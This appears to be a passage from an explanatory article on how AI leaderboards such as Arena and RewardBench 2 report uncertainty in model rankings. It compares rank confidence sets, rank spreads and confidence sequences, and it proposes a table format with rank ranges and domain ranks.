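The ranges described so far assume a single calculation, made after a number of items fixed in advance. But people check the standings as results arrive and often stop when a winner seems clear. Each check adds another chance of a false result. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked their ranks 200 times. Standard rank ranges with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. Khosravi and Huo's own method was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

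The method works like a series of bets that model A will beat model B. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes, say, a quarter of the current total on each item. If only A is right, the total grows by a quarter. If only B is right, it shrinks by a quarter. Otherwise it stays the same. If A is no better than B, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the betting continues, so reaching 20 is evidence that A is better. Fourteen items in a row that only A gets right would be enough (1.25¹⁴ = 22.7). To rank many models, the method combines the bets on all pairs and rules out every ordering that the evidence contradicts.

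The method can save a lot of computing because it can stop evaluating a model once it has settled the question about that model, such as whether it ranks in the top three. On MMLU results for 395 language models, identifying the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation. For the 20 best models alone, it took 31%, since they are harder to separate. The savings would matter more for slow judges than for conventional reward models.

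The guarantee holds only if the set of models is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a public leaderboard that keeps adding new ones.

The methods therefore cover different kinds of uncertainty:

| Method | What it allows for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rank confidence set, with prompts as the sample | Other prompts of the same kind | Other kinds of task |
| Bootstrap ranks | Other prompts of the same kind | Other kinds of task; near-ties, unless the draws are smaller |
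| Rank confidence set, with subjects as the sample | Other subjects, on average | The rank on any one new subject |
| Rank prediction interval | The rank on one new task from the same population | Tasks from a different population |
| PP-Rank | Too few votes, a biased judge and uneven choice of pairs | Changes in users or prompts |
| Rank confidence sequence | Repeated checks | Other kinds of task; models added later |

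None of these methods can detect contamination or training aimed at the test. A model that has memorized the answers would get a narrow range of ranks near the top.

### What leaderboards report now

LMArena, now called Arena, publishes more about uncertainty than most leaderboards. According to its help page, Arena gives each model a unique rank, a "rank spread", a score with a confidence interval and a vote count. Arena has also released the code that computes the ratings and intervals.

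The overlap rule gives each model a rank spread. The model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Neuhof and Benjamini compared these spreads with rank ranges based on pairwise tests and Holm's correction. The two methods gave the same range for 23 of the 45 models. For 21 others, the corrected range was wider, usually by one to three places. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest change, from 27–32 to 25–35. The spreads are therefore reasonable approximations, but somewhat too narrow for the error rate a reader would expect.

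Arena's advice on ties is less reliable. Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the same data, a version of Qwen3-235B has a spread of 9–11 and GPT-4.1 has a spread of 10–19, so by this rule they are tied. Yet their score intervals, 1038 to 1051 and 1023 to 1037, don't overlap, which is strong evidence that voters prefer Qwen. Two spreads can overlap because of uncertainty about other models. Deciding whether one model is better than another requires looking at the gap between those two.

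A rank spread also can't show whether users agree with each other. In the example by Haghtalab and colleagues, the top three models suit only 60% of users. A different population, in which every user's favourite is in the top three, produces the same results for every pair of models, and so the same ranks and spreads.

Reward model leaderboards do less to report uncertainty. The RewardBench 2 ranking by Malik and colleagues gives each model an average score and six domain scores, but no intervals for the scores or ranks.

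### A format for RewardBench 2

Stanford AIMS Lab's release of item-level results for 188 models makes a better format possible. The table below sketches this format for the top six of the 21 models in the published ranking. The rank ranges are simultaneous over all 210 pairs and assume a standard error of 1.15 points for every gap. A real version would calculate each gap's standard error from the item-level results.

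| Model | Score, with 95% interval | Rank | Rank range | Best and worst domain rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 ± 2.1 | 1 | 1–4 | 1, 10 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 2 | 1–6 | 1, 14 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 ± 2.1 | 3 | 1–10 | 1, 16 |
| PGRM | 80.0 ± 2.1 | 4 | 1–12 | 3, 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 ± 2.2 | 5 | 2–15 | 1, 21 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 ± 2.3 | 6 | 2–16 | 4, 18 |

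In the last two columns, the rank range shows how far a model might move with new prompts in the same six domains, and the domain ranks show how much its position depends on the type of task. For most developers, knowing that Gemini is first in Math and last in both Safety and Focus is more useful than knowing that its overall rank is uncertain. However, the domain ranks are only observed values, and neighbouring models in a small domain could easily swap places.

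Next to the table, the leaderboard could let readers pick any two models and see the gap between them with its uncertainty interval. This would keep readers from treating models with overlapping ranges as tied.

Comparing all 17,578 pairs of the 188 models on 1,824 items takes about 32 million subtractions, which is a negligible amount of computation. However, clear differences become harder to establish as the leaderboard grows. With a Bonferroni correction, two models must differ by 4.2 points to be clearly different when there are 21 models, but by 5.4 points when there are 188, if the standard error stays at 1.15. Using a resampling method that takes the correlations into account, or comparing only the models a reader selects in advance, could lower this threshold.

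Open benchmarks can easily publish item-level results. A hidden benchmark could publish them with ID numbers in place of the prompts, since the calculation depends only on which items each model got right.

Many ranges would be very wide, and narrowing them would take far more data. Gemini's 1.1-point lead over Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B would become significant with about four times as many prompts, if the lead stayed the same and a reader had chosen those two models in advance. RewardBench 2 would need about 15 times as many prompts as it has now, or more than 27,000, to separate them in a table that corrects for all 210 pairs.
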